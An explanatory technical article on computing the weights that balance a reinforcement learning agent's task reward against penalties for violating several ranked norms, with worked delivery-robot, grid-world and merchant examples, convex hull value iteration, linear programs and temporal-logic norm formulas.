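# Computing the weights that balance a learning agent's task against several norms

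## What the weights do when an agent has a task and several norms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The designer of a delivery robot, for example, might give it points for each parcel that arrives and deduct a few for every minute on the way. This reward for the job alone is the task objective. Most places where such agents work also have rules of conduct, which often rule out the quickest way of doing the job. Designers usually handle this by deducting points for breaking a rule too, and they must decide how many to deduct for each rule. Those numbers are the weights. If they are too low, the agent breaks a rule whenever doing so increases its total reward, and if they are too high, it may give up the job.

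### Decisions, rewards and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (for example, where a robot is and what it carries), a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

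Policies differ in how much reward they bring over the long run. To compare them, researchers add up the expected rewards and usually shrink the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fourth step counts as 7.29. The total V is the policy's value, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest V.

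An agent with a task and two norms needs three reward totals, one for each. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the agent a list of rewards at every step, one per objective. Summing the rewards for each objective gives a list of totals, called the policy's value vector. Neither of two value vectors may be better overall, since one policy can be better at the task and worse on a norm.

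The weighted sum multiplies each objective by its weight and adds the results, so that every policy gets a single score. It is attractive because it turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward, which any standard algorithm can solve. This works because weighting the long-run totals gives the same answer as weighting each step's rewards and then adding them up, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) show in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) still lists the fixed weighted sum as a case equivalent to standard reinforcement learning. Such a problem always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state.

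### From a norm to a penalty

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes norms as rules that define ideal behaviour. Its examples are ethical (help an injured person), social (stay in the right lane when not passing) and legal (stop at a red light). A norm can be an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and permissions mostly serve as exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right on red if it is safe.

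An agent can violate a norm, such as a "no entry" sign, but not a physical limit, such as a wall. Training therefore has to register violations and penalize them. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective, which receives −1 whenever the agent violates the norm and 0 otherwise. The long-run total for that objective is then minus the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted, and the weight converts this count into points.

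An agent can comply with many norms by doing nothing in particular. If a robot earns a point for each minute in which it blocks no doorway, it has a reason to prolong its trip. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore switched from rewarding compliance to penalising violations.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) objects that training agents with penalties alone does not guarantee what they learn, including which norm they favour when two conflict. With a weighted sum, that depends on the weights and on the rewards and penalties each policy would receive.

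### Four ways to deliver a parcel

Suppose a delivery robot has two norms. Norm 1 obliges it to give way to pedestrians, and Norm 2 prohibits it from driving through a quiet courtyard. The robot has four policies. It can drive straight to the customer, cutting off two pedestrians and crossing the courtyard. It can take a detour that avoids the crowd but still crosses the courtyard. It can go the long way and violate neither norm, or it can stay parked. The numbers are illustrative, and the violation counts are expected long-run totals.

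The score of a policy is

task value − w₁ · (violations of norm 1) − w₂ · (violations of norm 2),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two norms and the task has a weight of 1. The last three columns give the scores for three choices of (w₁, w₂).

| Policy | Task value | Violations of norm 1 | Violations of norm 2 | Score at (0.5, 1) | Score at (2, 1) | Score at (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
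| Straight | 10 | 2 | 1 | **8** | 5 | 2 |
| Detour | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | **6** | 3 |
| Long way | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The streets, the customer and the norms are the same in all three cases, and only the weights differ. With weights (0.5, 1), the robot drives straight and violates both norms. With (2, 1), it takes the detour and violates only norm 2. With (2, 4), it goes the long way.

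The robot takes the detour when w₁ is above 1.5 and w₂ is below 3. It takes the long way when w₂ is above 3 and 2w₁ + w₂ is above 6. For all other weights, except where routes tie, it goes straight.

So behaviour changes in jumps. With w₂ at 1, raising w₁ from 0.5 to 1 changes nothing, raising it to 1.6 removes every violation of norm 1, and raising it to 100 has no further effect. Hayes and colleagues warn designers about this for rewards generally. For example, doubling the reward for a power plant's output is not enough to double its average output. Larger problems have many more policies, so the jumps are smaller, but the pattern is similar. When Neufeld and colleagues trained agents to play Pac-Man under a norm against eating ghosts, larger penalties led to fewer violations and a lower game score, until both levelled off.

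The weight on one norm can also affect whether the agent obeys another. If w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 7, the robot goes the long way (4 points, against 3 for straight and 0 for the detour). It gives way to pedestrians even though violating that norm carries no penalty, because the only route that avoids the courtyard also avoids the crowd. In Pac-Man, where a second norm obliged the agent to eat a ghost early in the game, too high a penalty for eating ghosts could instead make the agent violate that obligation more often. A designer therefore can't set the weights one norm at a time and expect the agent to behave the same way when the norms are combined.

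### A weight is a price

Only the ratios between the weights, including the task's weight, affect which policies are selected. Hayes and colleagues scale all weights so that they sum to 1, while the 2025 paper on restraining bolts fixes the task's weight at 1. Both conventions select the same policies. For example, scaling the weights (1, 2, 4) for the task, norm 1 and norm 2 to sum to 1 gives (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). This divides every score by 7, so the ranking doesn't change.

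Changing the scale of only one objective, however, can change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the designer starts to award ten points where the robot used to earn one. The task values become 100, 70, 40 and 0. At the old weights of (2, 4), straight now scores 92, the detour 66 and the long way 40, so the robot goes straight among the pedestrians again, even though the norms and their weights are unchanged. To restore the earlier behaviour, the designer has to raise the weights to (20, 40). Some other ways of combining objectives avoid this problem. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, mention the Nash welfare function, which multiplies the objectives' values together instead of adding them as a weighted sum does. Multiplying one objective by ten then multiplies every policy's result by ten, so the ranking stays the same.

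A weight is best read as an exchange rate into task units. Roijers and colleagues use the example of a mine, where each objective is the amount of one mineral a policy digs up and each weight is that mineral's current price per kilo. For a norm, the weight is the most task value the agent will give up to avoid one violation. By taking the detour instead of driving straight, the robot gives up 3 units and avoids two violations of norm 1, or 1.5 units per violation, so the threshold for norm 1 is 1.5. By taking the long way, it gives up 3 more units and avoids one violation of norm 2, so the threshold for norm 2 is 3.

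These thresholds come from the street map. Most people would probably say that cutting off a pedestrian is worse than disturbing a courtyard, yet weights of 1.6 for pedestrians and 3.1 for the courtyard are enough to make the robot respect both. If the city opened a new path around the courtyard, with a task value of 6.5 and no violations, any weight above 0.5 would protect the courtyard, even though it would matter as much as before.

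The same thing happens with weights computed by an algorithm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tested their method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sundown, and its second was to keep out of dangerous areas. The algorithm, which looks for the smallest weights that enforce such a ranking, gave the first norm a weight of 15.5 and the second 57.5. In another set-up, the norm against dangerous areas received only 2.9. The other norm in that set-up was about what to do when bandits attack, and an option in the environment forced the merchant to move towards the market. I think this is fairly conclusive evidence that such weights don't measure moral importance, because the lower-ranked norm got the larger weight, and that norm's weight differed by a factor of about twenty between the two set-ups.

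### The convex hull and strict priority

Some policies are never best, whatever the weights. The robot that stays parked breaks no norms, like the one that goes the long way, but it delivers nothing, so it scores 4 units lower as long as the task has a positive weight. The other three policies form the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. In geometry, the convex hull of the four value vectors is the whole solid they span, and parked is one of its corners. Roijers and colleagues point out that in the literature on several objectives, the term covers only the part of the surface that some choice of weights can select.

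The hull contains the policies that a weighted sum can select, but it doesn't determine which one to choose. One way to choose is a strict priority order, in which no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. It works like a series of filters. If norm 1 ranks first, norm 2 second and the task last, the first filter keeps the policies with the fewest violations of norm 1, which removes straight. The second keeps those with the fewest violations of norm 2, which removes the detour. Of the two that remain, the long way has the higher task value, so it is chosen. If the task ranked second and norm 2 last, the detour would be chosen.

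Weights can reproduce the choice set by a ranking of objectives, and usually a wide range of weights works. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four actions and three objectives, in which the third objective ranks highest, then the first, then the second. Weights of (10, 1, 100) and (3, 1, 4) both select the action that follows from this ranking.

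But the weights match the strict priority order only for the policies available here. If the straight route's task value rose from 10 to 13, the robot at weights (2, 4) would score 5 by driving straight and 4 by going the long way, so it would drive straight and break both norms. Under the strict priority order, it would still go the long way.

If the long way carries a small risk, say 0.01 expected violations of norm 1, staying parked is the only policy that violates neither norm. An order that ranks both norms above the task then keeps the robot at the depot for good. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. If there is no risk in the garage and any risk outside it, the car never leaves. Under a weighted sum, the long way still beats parking as long as w₁ stays below 400. Above 400, and with w₂ high enough to rule out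 the detour, the robot also stays parked.

### What an algorithm needs to be told

The designer can't tell from the value vectors which weights are right. The vectors show what each policy delivers and violates, but not whether three units of task value are worth one trip through the courtyard. Roijers and colleagues point out that a problem with several objectives has no best policy without further information about how to prioritise the objectives. Designers often supply that information by adjusting the weights until they like the result. An algorithm can't judge whether a result is likeable, so someone has to state a target first. The algorithms in use accept roughly five kinds of target.

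- **A priority order** ranks the norms and the task, and the algorithm looks for weights under which the agent behaves as the ranking requires.
- **A violation budget** sets the highest expected number of violations of a norm that the designer accepts: a budget of zero for norm 1 and one for norm 2 would pick the detour, the most productive policy within those limits.
- **A floor for the worst-served objective** directs attention to whichever objective is doing worst, an idea close to the fairness functions that Vamplew and colleagues describe, which put the most weight on the lowest values.
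- **A score over behaviour** grades sample runs of a trained agent by whatever formula the designer writes, and the algorithm tries out weights until the grade stops improving.
- **People's choices** replace the formula with answers to questions, such as which of two policies a person would rather have, and the algorithm infers from the answers how that person trades one objective against another.

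## Computing the smallest sufficient weights exactly

If the designer's target is a strict priority order, an algorithm can compute suitable weights before training starts. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and his colleagues published such a method for a single moral value in 2021 and extended it to several ranked values in 2023. They look for positive weights under which every optimal policy is one that the ranking would select. This must hold for every optimal policy because a learning algorithm may settle on any policy that ties for the highest score, so a weight that only makes the right policy tie with a wrong one is too low.

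### One norm and one threshold

When there is only one weight to find, the calculation is a simple division. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives the example of a small grid game in which an agent finds rubbish blocking its way. The agent earns 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each step before that. On a separate moral objective, it loses 10 points if it throws the rubbish at another agent and earns 10 if it pushes the rubbish into a bin.

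Each of three policies is best for some range of the weight w on the moral objective. Throwing the rubbish at a neighbour has a task value of 4.67 and a moral value of −10. Avoiding hitting anyone has a task value of 2.27 and a moral value of 0. Using the bin has a task value of 0.59 and a moral value of 2.4. That moral value is 2.4 rather than 10 because the agent reaches the bin a few steps later, and later rewards count for less. The policies' scores are therefore 4.67 − 10w, 2.27 and 0.59 + 2.4w. Throwing is best when w is below 0.24, avoiding hitting anyone is best between 0.24 and 0.7, and using the bin is best above 0.7. The last two policies tie at 0.7, so the researchers set w to 0.71. They then trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state, and the agent learned to use the bin.

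The same division works for any process with a task and one norm. Let π be the policy that the ranking selects: of all the policies with the fewest violations, it has the highest task value. A rival policy ρ with more violations scores lower than π whenever

w > (task value of ρ − task value of π) / (violations by ρ − violations by π).

The numerator is how much the rival gains on the task, and the denominator is how much worse it does on the norm. The weight must exceed the largest value of this ratio over all rivals and all states. Rivals with as few violations as π but a lower task value need no separate condition, because the task has a weight of 1 and their lower task value already makes their weighted total lower than π's. For the delivery robot with only norm 1 in force, π is the detour, the only rival that cuts off pedestrians is the straight route, and the ratio is the threshold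 of 1.5 found earlier.

This proves that a sufficient weight exists, provided that there is a largest ratio. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar show that there is one because a process with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies that take one fixed action in each state. For example, ten states with four actions each allow about a million such policies. There are therefore finitely many ratios, so one of them is the largest, and any weight above it is sufficient.

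Without finiteness, the argument can fail. Suppose a robot can choose any speed x between 0 and 1, and speed x adds x units of task value and x² expected violations. The ratio of added value to added violations is 1/x, which has no upper limit as x approaches zero. At any weight w of at least 0.5, the best speed is 1/(2w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero, so no weight makes the robot fully compliant.

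Policies that choose at random don't cause the same trouble, even though Hayes and colleagues point out that the convex hull often contains infinitely many policies once randomness is allowed. A robot that tosses a coin between the straight route and the detour gains an average of 1.5 units over the detour and adds an average of one violation, which is again a ratio of 1.5. Mixing adds no higher ratios, so a finite set of policies with fixed actions is enough. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* relies on the same fact in its method for computing the hull.

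### Several ranked norms

For more than two objectives, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue by induction in the 2023 paper. They assume that suitable weights exist for any ranking of n − 1 objectives and show that they then exist for n. They set the top objective aside, find weights for the others, and combine those others into a single objective, their weighted sum. This leaves only two objectives, and the division above gives a weight for the top one.

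The published proof has a gap where it chooses the lower weights. It requires these weights to reproduce the lower part of the ranking among all policies, but they need to reproduce it among the policies that are already best on the top objective. To see the difference, suppose the delivery robot has a fifth policy, driving along the pavement, with a task value of 9, one violation of norm 1 and none of norm 2. Norm 1 ranks first, norm 2 second and the task last.

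Without norm 1, the pavement route is the best policy that stays out of the courtyard, and a weight of 1.1 on norm 2 is enough to make it win, with 9 points against 8.9 for the straight route. Restoring norm 1 with an enormous weight eliminates both routes. Of the policies left, the detour through the courtyard scores 7 − 1.1 = 5.9 and the long way scores 4. The robot therefore takes the detour, although the ranking selects the long way, and no increase in w₁ can change this.

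The repair is to choose the weight on norm 2 by comparing only the policies with the fewest violations of norm 1, which here are the detour, the long way and parking. The long way beats the detour if w₂ is above (7 − 4) / 1 = 3. With w₂ at 3.1 and only the original four policies, straight is worth 6.9 before any penalty for norm 1, and the long way is worth 4, so w₁ has to exceed (6.9 − 4) / 2 = 1.45. The theorem therefore still holds that, in a finite process, for any strict priority order there is a set of positive weights that selects the same policy. It follows that this policy always lies on the convex hull, so an algorithm can search for it there.

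### Updating sets of vectors

The algorithm first computes the hull. Listing every policy is infeasible in all but tiny problems, so the algorithm uses convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan (2008) developed in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* from a much older method for a single reward.

That older method, value iteration, stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the long-run reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It starts from arbitrary guesses and improves them by repeating the update

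Q(s, a) ← E[ r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. After enough rounds the numbers stop changing, and the best action in each state is the one with the highest number.

With several objectives the maximum is undefined, since none of the value vectors at s′ need be the largest until someone fixes the weights. Barrett and Narayanan therefore keep all the vectors that could still turn out to be best:

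Q(s, a) ← E[ r(s, a) + γ · hull( all vectors in the sets Q(s′, a′) ) ].

Here r(s, a) is a list of rewards and each Q(s, a) is a set of value vectors. The hull operation keeps only the vectors that are best for some choice of weights.

Suppose the delivery robot first decides how to leave the depot. If it crosses the courtyard, it reaches a gate, where it can push through the crowd or drive around it. Each vector lists (task, norm 1, norm 2), with −1 per violation and no discounting. At the gate, pushing through is worth (10, −2, 0) and driving around is worth (7, 0, 0). Both stay in the set because the better choice depends on the weight of norm 1. To get the set for "cross the courtyard" at the depot, the algorithm adds the immediate reward (0, 0, −1) to both, which gives (10, −2, −1) and (7, 0, −1). It then pools these with (4, 0, 0) for the long way and (0, 0, 0) for staying parked. If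 the designer considers only positive weights, parking is never best, so the algorithm removes it. The remaining three vectors are the hull from the earlier table.

The sets grow faster when outcomes are random. If crossing the courtyard led to one of two gates at random, with two options at each, the robot could have four plans, one for each combination of options. The algorithm would average the two vectors in each combination, weighted by the probabilities of the gates, and then discard the averages that are never best.

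The update gives correct results because, for any fixed weights, replacing each set by its highest weighted score turns the update into ordinary value iteration for the reward with those weights. A single run therefore produces sets that, as Roijers and colleagues put it, contain the optimal values for every choice of weights.

Barrett and Narayanan illustrate what gets discarded with a guinea pig in a maze that has four stashes of food. One has 1 unit of hay, another has 1 unit of carrot, a third has 0.6 of each, and the fourth has 0.7 of hay and 0.4 of carrot. If its weights for the two foods add up to 1, the guinea pig should choose the hay when its weight for hay is above 0.6, the carrot when that weight is below 0.4, and the third stash otherwise. It should never choose the fourth, even though no other stash has at least as much of both foods. Discarding such policies doesn't affect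 a strict priority order, which never selects them, but it does rule out some compromises that a designer might want.

Solving for all weights at once takes more computation as the sets of vectors grow. For n vectors per set and d objectives, a straightforward implementation takes up to about n^(2⌊d/2⌋) times as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. With 14 vectors, that factor is 196 for three objectives and about 7.5 million for seven. In the worst case, n equals the number of all policies with fixed actions. Barrett and Narayanan estimate that restricting the weights to positive values halves the computation needed for the hull operations for each objective. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use this restriction and call the result the partial convex hull.

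### From the hull to the weights

In its second step, the algorithm sorts the policies on the hull by the priority order and takes the top one. For the robot, that is again the long way.

The third step computes the weights with a linear program. This is a problem in which one looks for the lowest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves it quickly. The unknowns here are the weights of the norms, while the task's weight stays at 1. For every other policy π on the hull, there is a condition

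score of the top policy ≥ score of π + ε,

where ε is a small positive margin. All weights must be positive as well. If the agent can start in several states, the conditions have to hold for each of them.

For the delivery robot, the conditions are the two thresholds found earlier, with the margin added:

2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 6 + ε and w₂ ≥ 3 + ε.

Many weights satisfy them. Minimising w₁ + w₂ selects small ones. Raising w₂ by 1 lets w₁ fall by only 0.5, so the sum is smallest when w₂ is as low as the detour allows, which gives w₂ = 3 + ε and w₁ = 1.5. With ε = 0.01, the weights are (1.5, 3.01), the long way scores 4, and both rivals score 3.99.

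Without the margin, the program returns (1.5, 3) and all three routes score 4, so an agent trained on that reward could drive through the pedestrians and still be optimal. In their 2025 paper on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues include the margin ε in the program but set it to zero when they prove that every optimal policy follows the ranking. Their conclusion holds only when the margin is included.

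A margin of 0.01 is enough in theory but leaves little room for error in training, a drawback of minimal weights in general.

### Smallest by what measure

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want small weights because they assume that rewarding the agent costs the designer something, so their 2023 program minimises the top policy's total weighted value. This works in the rubbish game because the top policy earns moral points. Its score is 0.59 + 2.4w, so minimising the score lowers w to the threshold.

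The top policy's score can't identify the smallest sufficient weights if norms only carry penalties and that policy avoids them all. The long way scores 4 whether the weights are (1.5, 3.01) or (1000, 1000). Every set of weights that meets the conditions gives the same score, so the software returns whichever one it happens to reach.

If some violations are unavoidable, minimizing this measure pushes the weights up instead of down. Suppose the pavement outside the depot is so narrow that every policy, including parking, causes an extra half violation of norm 1. The differences between policies stay the same, and so do the conditions on the weights. But the long way now scores 4 − 0.5w₁, which falls without limit as w₁ grows, so the program meant to find the smallest weights has no solution.

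In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues changed the program to minimise the sum of the norm weights, as in the robot calculation above. They explain that the best possible value for their norm objectives is zero. Minimising the sum is the better choice for norms with penalties and for the kind of agent described here.

Even so, the sum depends on the units in which the designer counts violations. Suppose the penalty for crossing the courtyard is 10 points before weighting instead of 1. The long way is now best if 10w₂ is above 3 and 2w₁ + 10w₂ is above 6. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions have w₂ just above 0.6 and w₁ almost at zero. In task units, the weighted penalty is then about 6 for one trip through the courtyard and almost zero for cutting off a pedestrian, compared with 3 and 1.5 in the earlier solution. The robot takes the long way in both cases. Neufeld and colleagues avoid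 the arbitrary choice of units by setting the penalty for every violation to exactly 1 before weighting.

### The autonomous car

The 2023 paper tests the whole procedure on a simulated car in a small grid. The car can move up, left or right at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. For the task, it earns 14 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach it. It loses 10 points on a safety objective for running into a pedestrian and 10 on a comfort objective for driving over a bumpy area. Two pedestrians walk around the map and choose crossings at random. Safety ranks first, comfort second and the task last.

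The partial hull contains 14 policies, only one of which never harms pedestrians or comfort. The program gave weights of 1 for the task, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, assuming the paper lists them in its stated order of objectives. With those weights, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned the intended policy.

| | Task value | Penalty totals for the two harms |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the task alone | 10 | −20 and −7.5 |
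| Policy learned under the computed weights | 6 | 0 and 0 |

The car gives up 4 units of task value and causes neither kind of harm. (The paper's text and its vectors are inconsistent about which harm had the total of −20.) The higher-ranked objective again has the smaller weight. Each event carries a penalty of 10 points before weighting, which becomes 7.5 points for a bump and 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

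This is good evidence that the procedure works as the theory predicts in a problem with some randomness, but weaker evidence that the weights are minimal. The top policy has a value vector of (6, 0, 0), so its weighted value is 6 at any weights and the program had nothing to minimise. Weights of 0.15 on both harms would be enough to rule out the policy that is best for the task alone. If the car needed weights of 0.75 and 0.55, it must be because of the other 12 policies on the hull, whose values the paper doesn't list in its text.

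The learned behaviour also depends on how the values are ranked, as Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues report in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, another paper that uses the car. The hull already contains the top policy for every ranking, so to try a different one, the designer only has to repeat the sorting and the linear program.

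### Computing time

To measure how the required computation grows, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used WalkRoom, a generator of artificial grid worlds. Each dimension of the grid corresponds to one objective, and the agent receives a penalty on that objective whenever it moves along that dimension. The researchers varied the number of objectives from 2 to 9 and the size of each dimension from 2 to 9 cells, and ran each of the 64 configurations ten times on a 12-core machine.

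Half of the configurations took at most ten seconds, including all those with two or three objectives. Thirteen took more than ten hours. The table below shows the average time to compute the hull for grids of size 7. Its last column is that time divided by the number of states.

| Objectives | States | Time for the hull | Time per thousand states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 s | 2.4 s |
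| 5 | 16,807 | 49 s | 2.9 s |
| 6 | 117,649 | 696 s | 5.9 s |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 s (4.8 hours) | 21 s |

Computing the hull took almost all of the running time. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program together took about a hundredth of a second, even with seven objectives.

The researchers conclude that computation time grows exponentially with the number of values. That is true of WalkRoom, but each new objective there also multiplies the number of states by seven. From four objectives to seven, the time rose by a factor of about 3,000. If time is proportional to the number of states, the added states account for a factor of 343, which leaves a factor of about 9 for everything else, including the larger sets of vectors. A designer who adds a norm without adding many states may therefore see a much smaller increase in time than in WalkRoom.

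The computation can also take longer than expected. Neufeld and colleagues needed about two and a half hours on one processor core to compute the weights for their merchant who had to reach the market before sundown. That problem had only two norms and a task, and Barrett and Narayanan had thought that five or fewer objectives would probably be no great burden. Part of the reason is that the process needs extra states to keep track of norms with deadlines. From the WalkRoom times, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate that a standard test problem with six objectives and fewer than 500 states would take less than two seconds. This assumes that the time depends only on the numbers of objectives and states, but by Barrett and Narayanan's analysis it also depends on how many policies are on the hull, which varies between environments.

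### What the guarantee assumes

The method guarantees that an agent that maximises the weighted reward follows the priority order. The proof requires the process to be finite. The designer also has to know the process well, because convex hull value iteration in its basic form uses the probability of every next state after every action. Barrett and Narayanan suggest that the same idea could work with methods that learn from experience, if those methods can learn about many policies while following only one.

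Once the algorithm has computed and sorted the hull, the designer already has the policy that the ranking selects and could install it without using the weights. The weights are useful if a separate agent is going to do the learning. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe their work as designing an environment in which any agent that learns properly from a single reward will end up with the right behaviour. That makes sense for a training environment that many agents will use, or for an agent that has to keep learning. For a single robot in a fully known depot, it is simpler to install the policy directly.

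The penalties also have to be right, because the proof concerns only the numbers that the agent receives. If the designer forgot to penalise the robot for forcing cyclists off the road, the guarantee doesn't cover that behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues make a similar point about hand-specified moral rewards, and they derive the penalties from logical formulas to reduce such errors.

Discounting can make a policy that delays its violations rank as more compliant than one that commits fewer. With γ = 0.9, for example, two violations ten steps from now count as 0.70 together, less than one violation now.

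The top policy does not necessarily obey every norm. The 2021 version assumes that some policy does as well as possible on all the moral objectives at once, which the researchers summarise with the philosophers' phrase "ought implies can". The 2023 version drops this assumption, since the ranking of norms settles any conflict. Its guarantee is weaker because the agent breaks a lower-ranked norm whenever a higher-ranked one requires it.

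The conditions in the linear program cover only the states in which the agent may start. If someone carries the delivery robot across town and switches it on there, its routes will have different gains and losses, and weights of (1.5, 3.01) may be too low. The designer can prevent this by including more starting states, but this adds conditions and may require larger weights.

Finally, the agent has to find the optimum. Tabular Q-learning finds it in small problems if it tries every action often enough, as it did in both the rubbish game and the car test. Larger problems need neural networks, which estimate values for states the agent has never visited and can get those values wrong. At weights of (1.5, 3.01), an agent that scores within 0.01 points of the best possible score may still drive straight through the crowd.

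## Ranked norms written as logical formulas

Computed weights work well only if the penalties they multiply are well chosen. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wrote their penalties by hand, deciding which actions should lose points in which situations. That is manageable for a norm about rubbish and a bin, but many norms concern more than one moment. For example, whether a merchant has broken a duty to reach the market by sunset depends on where it has been since it left home.

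Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan handle such norms with a normative restraining bolt. The original restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019 for safe reinforcement learning, is named after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. It is a list of logical formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives when its behaviour makes the formula true. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues used formulas that describe violations instead, and gave each one a penalty chosen by trial and error. A year later, they added a ranking of the norms and an algorithm that computes the penalties from it.

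### Formulas for violations

The formulas are written in linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace records one run, listing for each step which simple statements are true (such as "at a tree" or "under attack") and which action the agent takes. Traces include actions because many norms are about them. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a procedure that checks only states would class every moment at a red light as a violation of the duty to stop, even if the agent was about to stop.

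The logic adds operators for time to the usual "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). Two of these time operators are enough here. ♢φ means that φ is true at some step. φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every earlier step. In the table, β is the condition that brings a norm into force, α is what the norm requires, and δ is a deadline.

| Obligation | What it demands | Formula for a violation |
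|---|---|---|
| Immediate | α whenever β is true | ♢(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | after β, α at every step until δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | after β, α at least once before δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

The maintenance formula becomes true if α fails before the deadline. The achievement formula becomes true if the deadline arrives before α happens. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so the formula for violating a ban on dangerous areas is ♢(at danger).

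Linear temporal logic can pick out the runs that contain a violation, which is enough for a penalty. These formulas don't express the norms themselves, though, and Neufeld and colleagues proved that no formula of the logic can. Suppose a formula meant "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. Its negation would mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so the negation would be true of every run. Both the formula and its negation would then be true of any compliant run, which is a contradiction.

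### Counting violations during a run

A standard translation turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a few internal states that reads the record one step at a time. The automaton for the sunset norm needs three states: "no duty open", "duty open" and "violated". The duty opens when the merchant is at home and closes when the merchant reaches the market. If the sun sets while the duty is open, the automaton moves to "violated" and the norm's objective receives −1.

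The algorithm then adds the automata's internal states to the state of the environment. The combined state contains everything about the past that the norms depend on, so the problem is again a Markov decision process and ordinary Q-learning applies.

The automaton also needs a reset rule, because a formula about something happening "at some step" stays true forever once it has happened. Neufeld and colleagues explain that without a reset, a merchant that had passed through one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid the next. The automaton therefore returns to its initial state after a violation of an immediate or achievement obligation. After a violation of a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so each further step of non-compliance adds another −1 for as long as the obligation lasts.

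The reset rule for maintenance obligations leaves a loophole. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its warning light on from the moment it enters a school street until it leaves, and the trigger is the single step of entering. If the light is off at that step, the automaton goes from "no duty open" to "violated" and back to "no duty open". It counts one violation, and the robot can drive the rest of the street with its light off without adding another. But a robot that enters with its light on and switches it off a step later loses a point for every remaining step. The designer can close the loophole by choosing a trigger that stays true, such as being in the school street.

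### Why the agent earns nothing for complying

An agent rewarded for complying may prolong its run, like the robot that earned a point for each minute it didn't block a doorway. This can happen because most norms are conditional, and in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. In AIhub's article about the 2025 paper, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), the researchers use the rule that vehicles must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A car that earned points whenever this rule was true would also earn them on every empty road.

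A better choice of reward doesn't always help. In an example from the 2024 paper, a merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree between it and the market. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant earns r points for every step at which it doesn't violate that norm. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

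- The merchant fights its way out, takes only ore and delivers it.
- It does the same but takes the wood as well.
- It stays where it is and keeps trying to escape, which never works. After 15 attempts, the run ends and it loses 50 points.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first policy beats the second only if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ = 103.1,

which is what the wood is worth at the moment the merchant could take it. The third policy lasts five steps longer than the first, so it collects r five more times. The first policy beats it only if

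r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸ + γ⁹ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹²) = 60.0.

No reward is both above 103.1 and below 60. The merchant will either take the wood or stay with the bandits.

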